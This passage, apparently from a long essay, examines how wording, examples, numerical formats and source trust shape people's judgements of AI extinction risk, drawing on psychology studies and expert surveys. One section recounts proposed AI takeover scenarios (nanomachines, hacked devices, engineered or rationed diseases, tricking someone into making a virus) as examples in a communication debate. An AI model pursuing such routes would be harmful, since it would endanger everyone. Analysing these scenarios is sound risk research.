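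*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky. They asked one group how likely it was that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another how likely it was that the trial would end in a not-guilty verdict or a hung jury. The second group's median estimate was higher. Some people in the first group had presumably forgotten about hung juries, but even those who remembered might have given the possibility more weight if they had seen it in print.

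Separate estimates for the parts of an event often add up to more than the estimate for the whole, which is another reason for caution with the 18 areas of AI risk. There is no standard correction, though. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which people's estimates for a complete set of possibilities added up to less than 100%.

Unpacking a claim, which means listing examples of what it covers, can make it seem less likely. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that typical examples made no difference to people's estimates, while atypical ones lowered them. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Tversky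 and Koehler had held that unpacking would generally make a claim seem more likely.

In an earlier study, *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), 162 students judged several short descriptions, including one of Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others estimated how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the descriptions, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an atypical one such as horses.

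An eight-year-old who hates any type of pet fits the description "hates horses or some other types of pets", so readers did not have to imagine a child who hates horses, which is hard to do. The researchers' explanation is that people understand a category in terms of its typical members. People who read "some types of pets" think of spiders or snakes without prompting, but those who read "horses or some other types of pets" think mainly about horses and leave spiders out of their judgement.

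The odd example lowered the students' estimates only when it was part of what they were judging, not when they merely had it in mind. Some students memorised a list of words that included "horses" and then answered the general question. Their average estimate was 55.0%, about the same as with no list. These averages come from only seven descriptions, and the effect was less certain when the researchers allowed for differences between the descriptions, so the later and larger body of work by Sloman and colleagues matters more.

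This may explain why a strange detail can weaken a warning. A reader who hears "AI could kill everyone" may think of wars, pandemics and hacked weapons, and put the chance at 5%. If the warning is "AI could kill everyone with self-replicating nanomachines, or in some other way", she may judge only the nanomachines. Suppose she thinks they have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The general claim must be at least that probable, and she has been given no reason to lower her 5%. The experiments on pets and diseases suggest she may lower it anyway. Nobody in these studies judged a claim about AI, so this is an extrapolation. A reader who already has a firm view might not be affected.

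A reader may also have a defensible reason to lower the 5%. If someone who has thought about the subject for years offers nanomachines as the best example, the reader may infer that the more ordinary routes don't work. Whether that inference is right depends on why the speaker chose the example.

Sloman and colleagues found that an unusual example can raise rather than lower people's estimates if there is better evidence for it than for the examples they would otherwise have considered. Across four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people gave higher estimates overall when a list's examples were diverse than when they were similar. One question was about a businessman travelling to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague" or some other European city, and the diverse version listed Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Perhaps cities in different parts of Europe made people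 think of more of the continent.

But adding detail can make a claim less convincing even when none of the detail is strange. In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011), listing an event's details often made it seem less likely, especially when people already had those details in mind. The list made the event feel more complicated, and people took that as a sign that it was improbable. A warning that lists ten familiar dangers may therefore be no more convincing for listing them, at least to readers who would have thought of them anyway.

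### How AI researchers answer narrower and broader questions

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. These surveys are the usual source for the claim that experts see a substantial risk of extinction, and they also include something similar to the flood experiment.

For the 2023 edition of their survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) collected predictions from 2,778 researchers and worded the extinction question in more than one way. The broad version asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for that version, from 1,321 answers. A narrower version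 asked about the same outcomes if caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 10%.

Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could lead to extinction. People might also cause extinction deliberately, with weapons that AI helped them design. The narrower question should therefore have had a lower answer than the broader one, or the same answer. Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests that its answer was higher because the wording included a cause, which made extinction easier to believe. Researchers who read only "future AI advances" had to think of a cause themselves.

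The doubling from 5% to 10% probably overstates the change in opinion. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next. The researchers' opinions still have value, but neither figure should be quoted without the question that produced it.

AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the broad question now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. That median matched the narrower question's median from a year earlier, so the change in wording in 2023 made as much difference to the median as a year of new evidence and argument did.

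The wording may have mattered less in the newer survey. It again used three versions of the question, and the mean across all of them was 18.2%, almost the same as for the broad version alone, so the other two must have averaged about 18% between them. One of those two could still have drawn higher answers than the other, and the medians can't be worked out from the means.

There was a much larger gap in the researchers' forecasts of AI progress. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and a 50% chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation by 2098, 56 years later. A job is largely a collection of tasks, so it is odd to expect machines to be able to do all tasks half a century before they can do all jobs. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors can't fully explain the gap, though they think differences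 in definition and wording contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

The medians also support a milder claim than people often take from them. Both extinction questions included permanent and severe disempowerment, which humanity could survive. A journalist who writes that "AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction" has made the claim more specific than the question, and a researcher who answered 10% might give extinction alone a much lower probability. A sceptic can therefore object to that headline without disputing the survey.

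### The dispute over nanotechnology

People who are told that AI could kill everyone usually want to know how. Yudkowsky has often answered with nanotechnology, which means building machines molecule by molecule. In his story, a superintelligence designs microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone on Earth at the same moment. He prefers this example because he thinks detailed analysis has shown that such machines are physically possible.

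The nanomachine example is meant to show why waiting until an AI misbehaves and then fighting it would fail. That plan fails if the AI has even one way to kill everybody without warning, so the nanomachines only have to be possible, even if an AI wouldn't actually choose them.

However, many listeners stop paying attention when they hear the word "nanotechnology". A blogger who wants people to take AI risk seriously complained that the premises of an argument should be more plausible than its conclusion, and that for most people nanotechnology isn't. A technical book on the subject doesn't help a doubter. He would have to learn a good deal of chemistry to judge machines that no one has built, and he has no more reason to do that than to read the literature on homeopathy before dismissing it. The blogger would begin with abilities that most people already grant to computers, such as speed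 and memory, and argue only that the risk deserves attention. His argument is easier to accept partly because its conclusion is much weaker.

Others have kept the strong conclusion but described more familiar ways for an AI to bring it about. An AI could break into internet-connected devices and hold them hostage, cutting off power through smart meters and making cars crash. It could release several engineered diseases and use ordinary robots to keep its computers running. Or it could spread one disease and ration the medicine, so that a small workforce stayed alive to maintain its hardware. The person who proposed the rationed medicine said it sounded less like science fiction to listeners than nanotechnology did, but he had tried it on fewer than ten people, and no one else in the dispute offered much more direct evidence.

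Defenders of the original example had two replies. The first was that any example, familiar or not, can show only what an AI could do. A weak chess player can't predict a stronger program's next move, and people in the eleventh century would have been surprised by the cold air from an air conditioner even if they had built it from a plan. An AI far cleverer than us would presumably find something better than whatever we think of. This is a fair answer to sceptics who can't see how it would be possible, but not to those who don't think it will happen, because a possible event can still be very unlikely.

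The other reply was that a familiar example invites a narrow fix. Someone who hears about hacked devices suggests better computer security, and someone who hears about engineered diseases suggests better vaccines. Listeners imagine a film in which the heroes beat the plague and track the machine to its hiding place. Supporters of the familiar examples accepted that this happens but thought the examples were still worth using. They would rather people believed in a real danger and overrated one remedy than believed that software can't affect the physical world.

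The disease example faced a more technical objection. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who run its power stations and chip factories, so it would first need a way to replace them. Nanomachines could replace them in Yudkowsky's story, which a disease could not do. Supporters of the familiar examples answered that existing robots might be enough. A defender of nanotechnology agreed that a superintelligence could probably rebuild an economy with today's robots, but denied that a moderately intelligent system could. On his view, the disease example works only if the AI is more than moderately intelligent. A sceptic who found the nanomachines incredible may find it just as incredible that a superintelligence could run industry with today's robots after everyone had died.

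One suggestion was to keep several different scenarios ready and stress that each is only one of many possibilities. The experiments with European cities give this some support, since people gave higher estimates when the lists were more varied. A varied list would also make a single fix less tempting. Redden and Frederick's experiments count against the suggestion, because each added scenario makes the warning more complicated.

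Adding detail to a risk claim can draw new objections. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, published in September 2026, reported that some people in AI reject the doomsday story partly because it has so few details. Among the story's supporters, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making a deadly virus, and Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objected that the task is like building with Lego without instructions, and that the whole thing collapses if one piece is out of place.

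The structure of the argument determines how far an objection like Xing's should lower someone's estimate of the general risk. If the virus were a necessary step, ruling it out would reduce the risk to zero. If it were one of the ten independent 5% routes described earlier, ruling it out would lower the risk from 40% to 37%. But Xing's point may apply to more than viruses. If it is hard for software to do anything complicated in the physical world, every route becomes less likely, and halving the chance of each one would lower the total to about 22%.

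## The same claim in concrete words, stories and numbers

Writers can reword a warning without changing what it claims. They can use more concrete words, replace a number with "unlikely", or write "1 in 50" instead of "2%". The claim still needs the same evidence to support it, so in principle a sceptic's judgement of that evidence should stay the same. Stories are different, because a story about a danger nearly always adds another claim.

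### Concrete words

In 2010 the psychologists Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people find a statement more believable when its wording is concrete. They gave 46 students at the University of Basel 52 trivia statements, half of them true, on subjects that few of the students would know about. Each statement had two versions. The concrete version contained a verb for an action, as in "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson". The abstract version said that the play "is by" Dickens. (Both are false, since Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote it.)

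The students rated the concrete versions as more likely to be true. The effect size was 0.48 (Cohen's dz, the average difference between a person's two sets of ratings divided by how much that difference varies from person to person), which is fairly large for such a small change of wording.

Hansen and Wänke thought the reason was vividness, and their second experiment pointed to that as the most likely cause. "Wrote" gives the reader more of a picture, a man with a pen, than "is by" does. The researchers also thought the wording had to suit the reader's state of mind. Concrete statements gained most when the experimenters had first got people thinking concretely, or when a statement appeared in the foreground of a landscape photograph rather than the distance.

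If this were right, campaigners could make a warning more credible just by choosing better verbs, and few readers would notice. Other researchers used the finding in work on political persuasion and eyewitness testimony. By August 2018 the paper had 102 citations, but nobody had independently repeated the experiment.

Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the original experiment twice, after registering their plan and asking Hansen for advice. After exclusions, their first experiment had 246 students in classrooms in Britain and the United States, and their second had 220 English speakers online. Together, that was about ten times the original number. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), the classroom average was 3.57 for concrete statements and 3.54 for abstract ones. The online averages were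 3.66 and 3.63. The effect sizes were 0.08 and 0.11, and neither was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals had upper limits of 0.18 and 0.22, so both experiments are strong evidence against an effect as large as the original.

A very small effect remains possible. Both differences went in the predicted direction, and telling an effect of 0.1 from no effect would take a much larger sample. Henderson and colleagues also compared "no effect" with an effect of around the original size. "No effect" fitted the classroom results 3.45 times better and the online results about twice as well, which is fairly weak evidence for no effect at all.

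The changes they made to the experiment don't obviously explain why the original result failed to appear. Hansen suggested that trivia about Switzerland might feel remote to Britons and Americans, so they replaced those items with local ones, such as a statement about London's surveillance cameras, but this made no real difference. An effect of this kind also seems more likely with trivia than with familiar topics, because someone who knows nothing about an obscure play has little except the sentence to go on. A sceptic who has already thought about AI has much more to go on, so she is unlikely to find a warning better supported because it says "AI kills people" instead of "AI is lethal to people". Concrete words might still help her understand what the warning claims, but the trivia experiments did not test this.

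### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Her team wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. In total, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

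Both kinds of story raised concern, but stories about one victim raised it slightly more. Concern was 0.06 lower after a statistical story (regression coefficient = −0.06, p = .016). That difference is statistically significant, but hardly anyone would notice it on an ordinary five- or seven-point rating scale.

Readers found the victim stories more vivid, and vividness accounted for about two thirds of the gap (0.04 of the 0.06). After the researchers adjusted for vividness and how controllable the risk seemed, the remaining 0.02 could easily have been chance. (One figure caption in the post describes the victim stories as less vivid, which contradicts the analysis and is probably a mistake.) The researchers conclude that vividness explains the effect. This is plausible, but they did not assign vividness at random, and readers might have called a story vivid because it alarmed them.

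Ward's team measured concern, which can rise without any change in a person's estimate of the probability. They did not ask participants whether a story supported a claim about AI. A story about one person harmed by a biased facial-recognition system can establish that such harm is possible, which is a finding about a hazard, while statistics about how many people the system harms are evidence about the risk. The story version caused slightly more concern, although it gave less evidence about the size of the problem.

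The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The other stories came from news reports, but this one was set in an imagined future, so it contained no evidence that anything like it had ever happened. A sceptic could be upset by the story and still be right to point this out.

The team thinks that people who warn of existential risk should learn from this, because billions of possible victims have no names or faces. They compare two ways to explain the danger. One is a thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell. The other is a scenario in which AIs able to do human work could earn money and buy or rent hardware until there were billions of them. The team recommends the second as easier to imagine, but they did not test the two explanations. Although a strawberry is tangible, the second passage is easier to follow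 because it explains how the danger could arise. That explanation depends on the claims that AIs could earn enough money and that their numbers would grow quickly, and a sceptic can dispute both.

### Stories about the reader's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people helped to write stories about themselves. Participants told an AI program about their circumstances, and it wrote the opening of a story in which a distant risk affected them personally. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the program suggested phrases they could accept or ignore.

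In the story for the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the story for the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites had disrupted everyday life. For comparison, some participants read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Neither experiment was about AI risk.

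Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two experiments. Its effect on support for the relevant policies was less consistent. Support for satellite security was 0.54 standard deviations higher than after reading the expert's story and 0.67 higher than after unrelated writing. For science funding, the differences were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 difference was not statistically significant.

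Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer views about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's attitudes to it. The researchers did not vary how firm people's views were, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. If this explanation is right, committed sceptics about AI would probably resemble the science-funding group. A personal story might make a catastrophe feel closer to them but do little to change their opinion of it.

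The satellite stories may also have taught people how much they rely on satellites, for instance when paying by card. Many participants said they hadn't realised this. Learning it is a good reason to take a warning about satellites more seriously, regardless of how vivid the story was.

We can learn more about sceptics from the participants' complaints. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and criticism. It helped some people to picture the consequences. Others did not believe that anyone would wait so long, especially with cancer, or that funding cuts would be the cause. In the second experiment, the most common complaint was implausibility, which accounted for 29 of the 78 substantive complaints. One participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

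Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a trade-off between specificity and credibility. "You will wait 14 months" is easier to picture than "you will wait longer", but it is also a stronger claim, which gives doubters something definite to reject. Complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, yet attitudes changed more there, so a story that some people find far-fetched can still be persuasive on average.

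### What number is "unlikely"?

People who warn of a danger usually say how likely it is, often in words rather than numbers. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance, and that this vagueness leaves room for people's attitudes to influence the number they infer. Two people can therefore agree that an AI catastrophe is "unlikely" even though one thinks it ten times as likely as the other does.

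The choice of words also directs attention towards an event or away from it. The psychologist Teigen (2025) recalls inventing two economic forecasters to show this. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". The second phrase suggests a higher probability but makes a listener think of the price falling short. "There is a chance that AI will kill everyone" and "it is unlikely that AI will kill everyone" could both describe a 5% risk, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that phrases like the second make climate science harder to communicate.

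The number people attach to a probability phrase also depends on the outcome it describes. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what number they thought their doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" to describe the likelihood of warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. People gave different numbers for the same phrase depending on the condition. Earlier researchers had attributed such differences to how common people think an event is. Weber and Hilton found that its severity also matters, and that neither factor fully explains the differences.

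Severe events are often rare, so it is hard to separate the influence of how bad an outcome is from the influence of how common it seems. In 2011 Adam Harris and Adam Corner separated them by changing how bad an outcome was without changing how common it seemed. People read a higher probability into the same phrase when the outcome was worse. Harris (2022) cites this experiment and four other studies, including Weber and Hilton's, as evidence that severity can influence how people understand such phrases.

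Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, found the opposite, that people took the same phrase to mean a lower probability when the outcome was worse. A possible reason is that listeners expect speakers to use stronger words about worse outcomes, and correct for it. A sceptic who thinks that AI campaigners exaggerate may well make this correction and take "likely" to mean "perhaps". Human extinction is as severe as an outcome can be and has never happened, so it is hard to guess whether a listener told that it is "unlikely" will assume a higher or lower probability than the speaker meant.

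Stating a number removes the vagueness, but the number can still seem larger or smaller depending on what it describes. In two studies reported in *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* (1997), people judged probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 for 30 hazards, half of which could cause a catastrophe. They rated the same probability as larger when the hazard could cause a catastrophe. This is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who calls a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe "large" may mean that it is too large to accept, which is a judgement about what to do rather than about the odds.

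Other results are harder to defend in that way. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, gave people experts' numerical forecasts and found that the context still changed how certain the event felt. Context could have this effect without changing people's beliefs about how common the event was, if it made the event seem more typical. Patt and Schrag describe a similar experiment about the risk of catching malaria on a trip. People who had read that the trip was to Calcutta later remembered a higher number than those who had read that it was to Honolulu.

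Giving a number seems to protect forecasters when something they called unlikely happens. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, such events should happen one time in five, but people tend to treat the forecast as an error when one does. *When unlikely outcomes occur* consistently found in its experiments that forecasters lost the least credibility when their forecast had been a number.

### From 2% to one in thirty million

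The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect than any described so far when it changed how people wrote down their answers. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on the threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 2%.

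In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same group of graduates to give their answers as "1 in X". It first showed them ten example probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. The median answer for extinction from AI fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000.

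One explanation is that people answering in percentages think of whole numbers from 1 to 99, so the smallest answer they consider is 1%. They mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, where X is enormous. But the follow-up survey also added the list of examples, several of them extremely improbable, which may have lowered the answers. A forum commenter proposed a way to separate the two explanations. Some people would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others would answer as "1 in X" after seeing more common events, such as a die landing on five.

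Another commenter's intuition was that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, though they are the same. On this view, people who think extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely will give very different numbers depending on the format.

The lower figure is not a reliable measure of what the public believes. Taken literally, it means that a random baby is three times as likely to become president as AI is to wipe out humanity this century, and few of the people who gave such answers can have thought that through. But the 2% may be just as unconsidered. Most respondents probably had no number in mind before someone asked, only a sense that extinction from AI was very unlikely, and the figure they gave depended on the question format.

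The effect of evidence depends heavily on which figure someone gives as a prior. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise a prior of 2% to just over 50%, but a prior of 1 in 30 million only to about 1 in 600,000. The same graduate, with the same vague feeling, could have given either prior. Asking a sceptic for her prior may therefore clarify a disagreement less than it seems to, unless she has thought about the number in more than one form.

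### Reading a quoted p(doom)

Most quoted p(doom) figures are percentages from experts, who may be less affected by the format than the public is. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought so, because most of the tournament's experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% supports this a little, since at least half of them were willing to go below 1%. But an effect much smaller than the public's could still be very large. If the experts' estimate fell by a factor of a thousand, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

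A p(doom) is therefore more useful for comparing people than for measuring the danger. The experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same format, so the format alone is unlikely to explain the eightfold gap between them. Their disagreement also seems persistent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives for sharing good arguments, did not move either side much. It is much riskier to compare an expert's 3% with the chance of dying from lightning, because the lightning figure comes from counting deaths and the expert's comes from judgement. Nobody knows what the expert would have said if the question had asked for "1 in X".

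It also helps to check which outcome a number describes. The median expert in the tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, and 3% for extinction caused by AI. A writer who quoted the 6% as a p(doom) would double the experts' estimate of the risk from AI.

Very low figures need as much care as high ones. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters in the tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. They probably meant a number too small to be worth typing, which on a percentage scale could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Evidence just strong enough to persuade a sceptic who means 1 in 1,000 would be about a million times too weak to persuade one who means 1 in a billion. If they did mean exactly zero, no evidence could ever change their minds, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood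 ratio are still zero.

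## Extreme claims and trust in the person who warns

Most people who hear a warning about AI can't check the evidence themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the person giving the warning. That decision depends partly on what the person claims. People who hear a strange claim from someone they don't know may change their minds about the subject, or they may conclude that the speaker doesn't know what he is talking about.

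The psychologists Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko tested how extreme a claim can get before it becomes less persuasive. In 1966 they gave people a message about how much sleep adults need, with recommendations ranging from eight hours a night down to none. They attributed it to either a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist or the director of a YMCA. The director changed people's opinions most when he recommended three hours, and the physiologist did so when he recommended one.

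Bochner and Insko had expected both speakers to lose influence if their claims became extreme enough. Nemecek (1985) points out in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* that the physiologist's influence dropped sharply at zero hours, but the drop was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a highly trusted speaker loses influence by making extreme claims.

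The study also measured how far people moved towards a claim, which is different from whether they accepted it. Someone who used to say eight hours and now says six has moved towards a recommendation of one hour, but still thinks that recommendation is badly wrong. An extreme warning about AI might likewise make people more worried even if hardly anyone believes it.

Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith had found a similar pattern in 1963. Nemecek recounts their explanation that a message contradicting our opinion makes us uncomfortable, and if we can't argue back, we can either change our opinion or think less of the speaker. It is much easier to think less of a YMCA director than of a Nobel laureate for saying that adults need only an hour's sleep.

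Nemecek tested 183 students and found that a message's distance from their own opinion made a difference even when the level of surprise stayed the same. Extreme messages are usually surprising too, and he had suspected that surprise explained their whole effect. To check, he distinguished between how far a message was from the students' own opinion and how far it was from what they expected that speaker to say.

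### How a claim changes trust in its source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked out how a listener should revise her opinion of a claim and her trust in its source together. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable source's reports have no connection with the truth. The listener starts with three probabilities:

- h is her prior for the claim.
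- r is the chance that the source is reliable.
- a is the chance that an unreliable source would make this claim anyway.

She could hear the claim because the source is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability hr, or because the source is unreliable and says it anyway, which has probability (1 − r)a. After hearing it, she should therefore have

posterior for the claim = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

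updated trust in the source = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that an engineer is reliable, and thinks an unreliable engineer would make any given alarming claim 10% of the time. The engineer says that some software will cause accidents, which she had thought 30% likely. Her probability for the claim rises to about 95%, and her trust in him rises to 92%. If he had instead said that the software would end humanity, which she had thought 0.1% likely, her probability for the claim would rise to about 4%, and her trust in him would fall to 4%.

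The engineer's word has a likelihood ratio of 41 in both cases. It makes the accident claim very probable, while the extinction claim becomes 40 times more probable than it was but remains improbable. Her trust in him moves in opposite directions because, by the second formula, it rises if h is greater than a and falls if h is less than a. She therefore trusts him less if she had thought his claim less likely to be true than an unreliable person was to make it.

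People with different priors will therefore draw different conclusions about the same speaker. A listener who gave extinction a 10% chance beforehand would raise that to 82%, and her trust in the engineer would stay at exactly 80%. She and the sceptic might then argue about the engineer's character when they really disagree about how likely extinction was before the engineer spoke.

An extreme claim can also make an ordinary one less credible. Suppose the engineer makes both claims, and that they are independent except that both come from him. A listener who considers them together should give the accident claim a probability of 37.5%, down from the 95% it would have on its own, and the extinction claim 11%, up from 4%. These figures assume that the engineer is reliable about both claims or neither. A real listener could trust him about accidents but not about extinction, and the accident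 claim would then lose much less credibility.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their trust in this way. Participants read claims on everyday subjects, some expected and some unexpected. One expected claim was that drinking plenty of fluids is among the best remedies for a severe cough. In the unexpected version, the remedy was Valium. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict.

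In an experiment with 131 people, expected claims raised the speaker's rated reliability by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 10, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 people, expected claims raised it by 0.51, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.20, which was too small and uncertain to distinguish from no change. So it isn't clear how much trust people lose by making an unexpected claim.

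The researchers also found that people took an unreliable speaker's word as evidence for the opposite, which Bovens and Hartmann's model doesn't allow. In the model, an unreliable person's word is worthless, so it shouldn't change the listener's belief. When other participants rated how convincing the claims were, an unreliable speaker lowered the rating by 0.72 in one experiment and by 1.73 in the repeat. If some sceptics feel this way about AI executives, an executive's warning could leave them less convinced of the danger than they were before.

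### When making the claim is evidence

The sceptic in the example assumed that an unreliable engineer would be as ready to predict extinction as to predict accidents. That may be unfair to the engineer. If a colleague tells you there is a horse in the office car park, you will probably believe her, however unusual that is, because people rarely say such a thing when it isn't true. Robin Hanson, whose view of UFO sightings Thorstad criticised, argues in *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?* (2007) that a surprising claim on an uninteresting topic is usually surprising evidence, since people rarely make such claims without good reason.

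In the model, this means that a should be smaller for stranger claims. Here is what happens to the extinction claim, with a prior of 0.1% and initial trust of 80%, as a changes:

| Chance that an unreliable source would say it anyway | Probability of the claim afterwards | Trust in the source afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 1% | 29% | 29% |
| 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

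The same claim from the same person can leave a listener 80% confident that it is true or less than 1% confident, depending on how likely she thinks unreliable people are to make such claims. She has to put that probability below about 0.4% to consider the claim more likely true than false.

Hanson thinks that whether an extraordinary claim deserves belief depends partly on who makes it. People have reasons to exaggerate or play down what they know about interesting topics, and they don't always act sensibly even by their own standards. He calls this unpredictability noise. An extraordinary claim from someone with little noise is extraordinary evidence, but one from a noisy person is more likely to reflect unusual noise than an unusual truth. Noise also grows exponentially as a claim passes from person to person, so a long chain of reports seems unable to provide extraordinary evidence.

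The end of humanity is about as interesting as a topic can be, so the example of the horse in the car park is a poor guide to it. Hanson's blog post *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* deals with disasters more directly. It assumes that the chance of a disaster more severe than x is proportional to x^(−v), so larger disasters are rarer. Someone receives an imperfect signal of how bad the next disaster will be and announces an estimate. He gains from being accurate, but he also gets more attention the worse the disaster he announces.

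A listener should reduce the announcer's estimate because the announcer wants attention, and reduce it again because large disasters are rare, which matters more if the announcer is erratic. Hanson measures severity on a logarithmic scale, where subtracting a fixed amount means dividing the estimate by a fixed number. If the right divisor is 100, a warning of a million deaths should be read as 10,000, and a warning of a billion as 10 million.

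The reduction for rarity grows quickly with noise. If v is 1, a severity estimate with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms should be divided by 2.7, and one with a standard deviation of 2 by about 55. (Hanson's post multiplies v by the standard deviation, but the algebra requires its square.) Experts who disagree widely about AI are giving noisy estimates, so on this model a listener has reason to discount the most alarming ones heavily. The model fits extinction imperfectly, though, because it puts no upper limit on a disaster's size, while the number of deaths can't exceed the whole population.

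Hanson built the model to explore a disagreement with Yudkowsky about when people should demand extraordinary evidence. Hanson thought they should demand it when others too easily claim more than they can justify (a large *a* in the model), and Yudkowsky when the claim has a very low prior (a small *h*). Someone trying to persuade a sceptic needs to know which concern the sceptic has. A speaker's spotless record helps if the sceptic is worried about overclaiming, but does little if she simply thinks extinction is very improbable.

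### Repeated warnings

When people predict catastrophe all the time, listeners naturally conclude that they would do so whether or not the danger was real, and stop listening. Sometimes the listeners are right. A man who predicts the end of the world every spring would have predicted it this spring whatever the facts were, so his latest prediction is almost no evidence that the world is about to end.

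Repeating a warning doesn't by itself make someone unreliable. A reliable person who saw a lasting danger would also keep mentioning it, just as a doctor tells a smoker at every visit to quit. Reliability depends on how often the speaker gives such warnings when there is no danger, which is hard to count with AI because people disagree about which past warnings were false. The fact that everyone is still alive disproves a warning that AI would kill everyone by last year, but not a warning that it could do so one day. Listeners also have more reason to take notice of someone who has never called anything else catastrophic than of someone who says it about every new technology.

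A warning can be much stronger when several people reach it separately than when it comes from one person. *Testimony* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) describes "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an odd report from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a plausible one.

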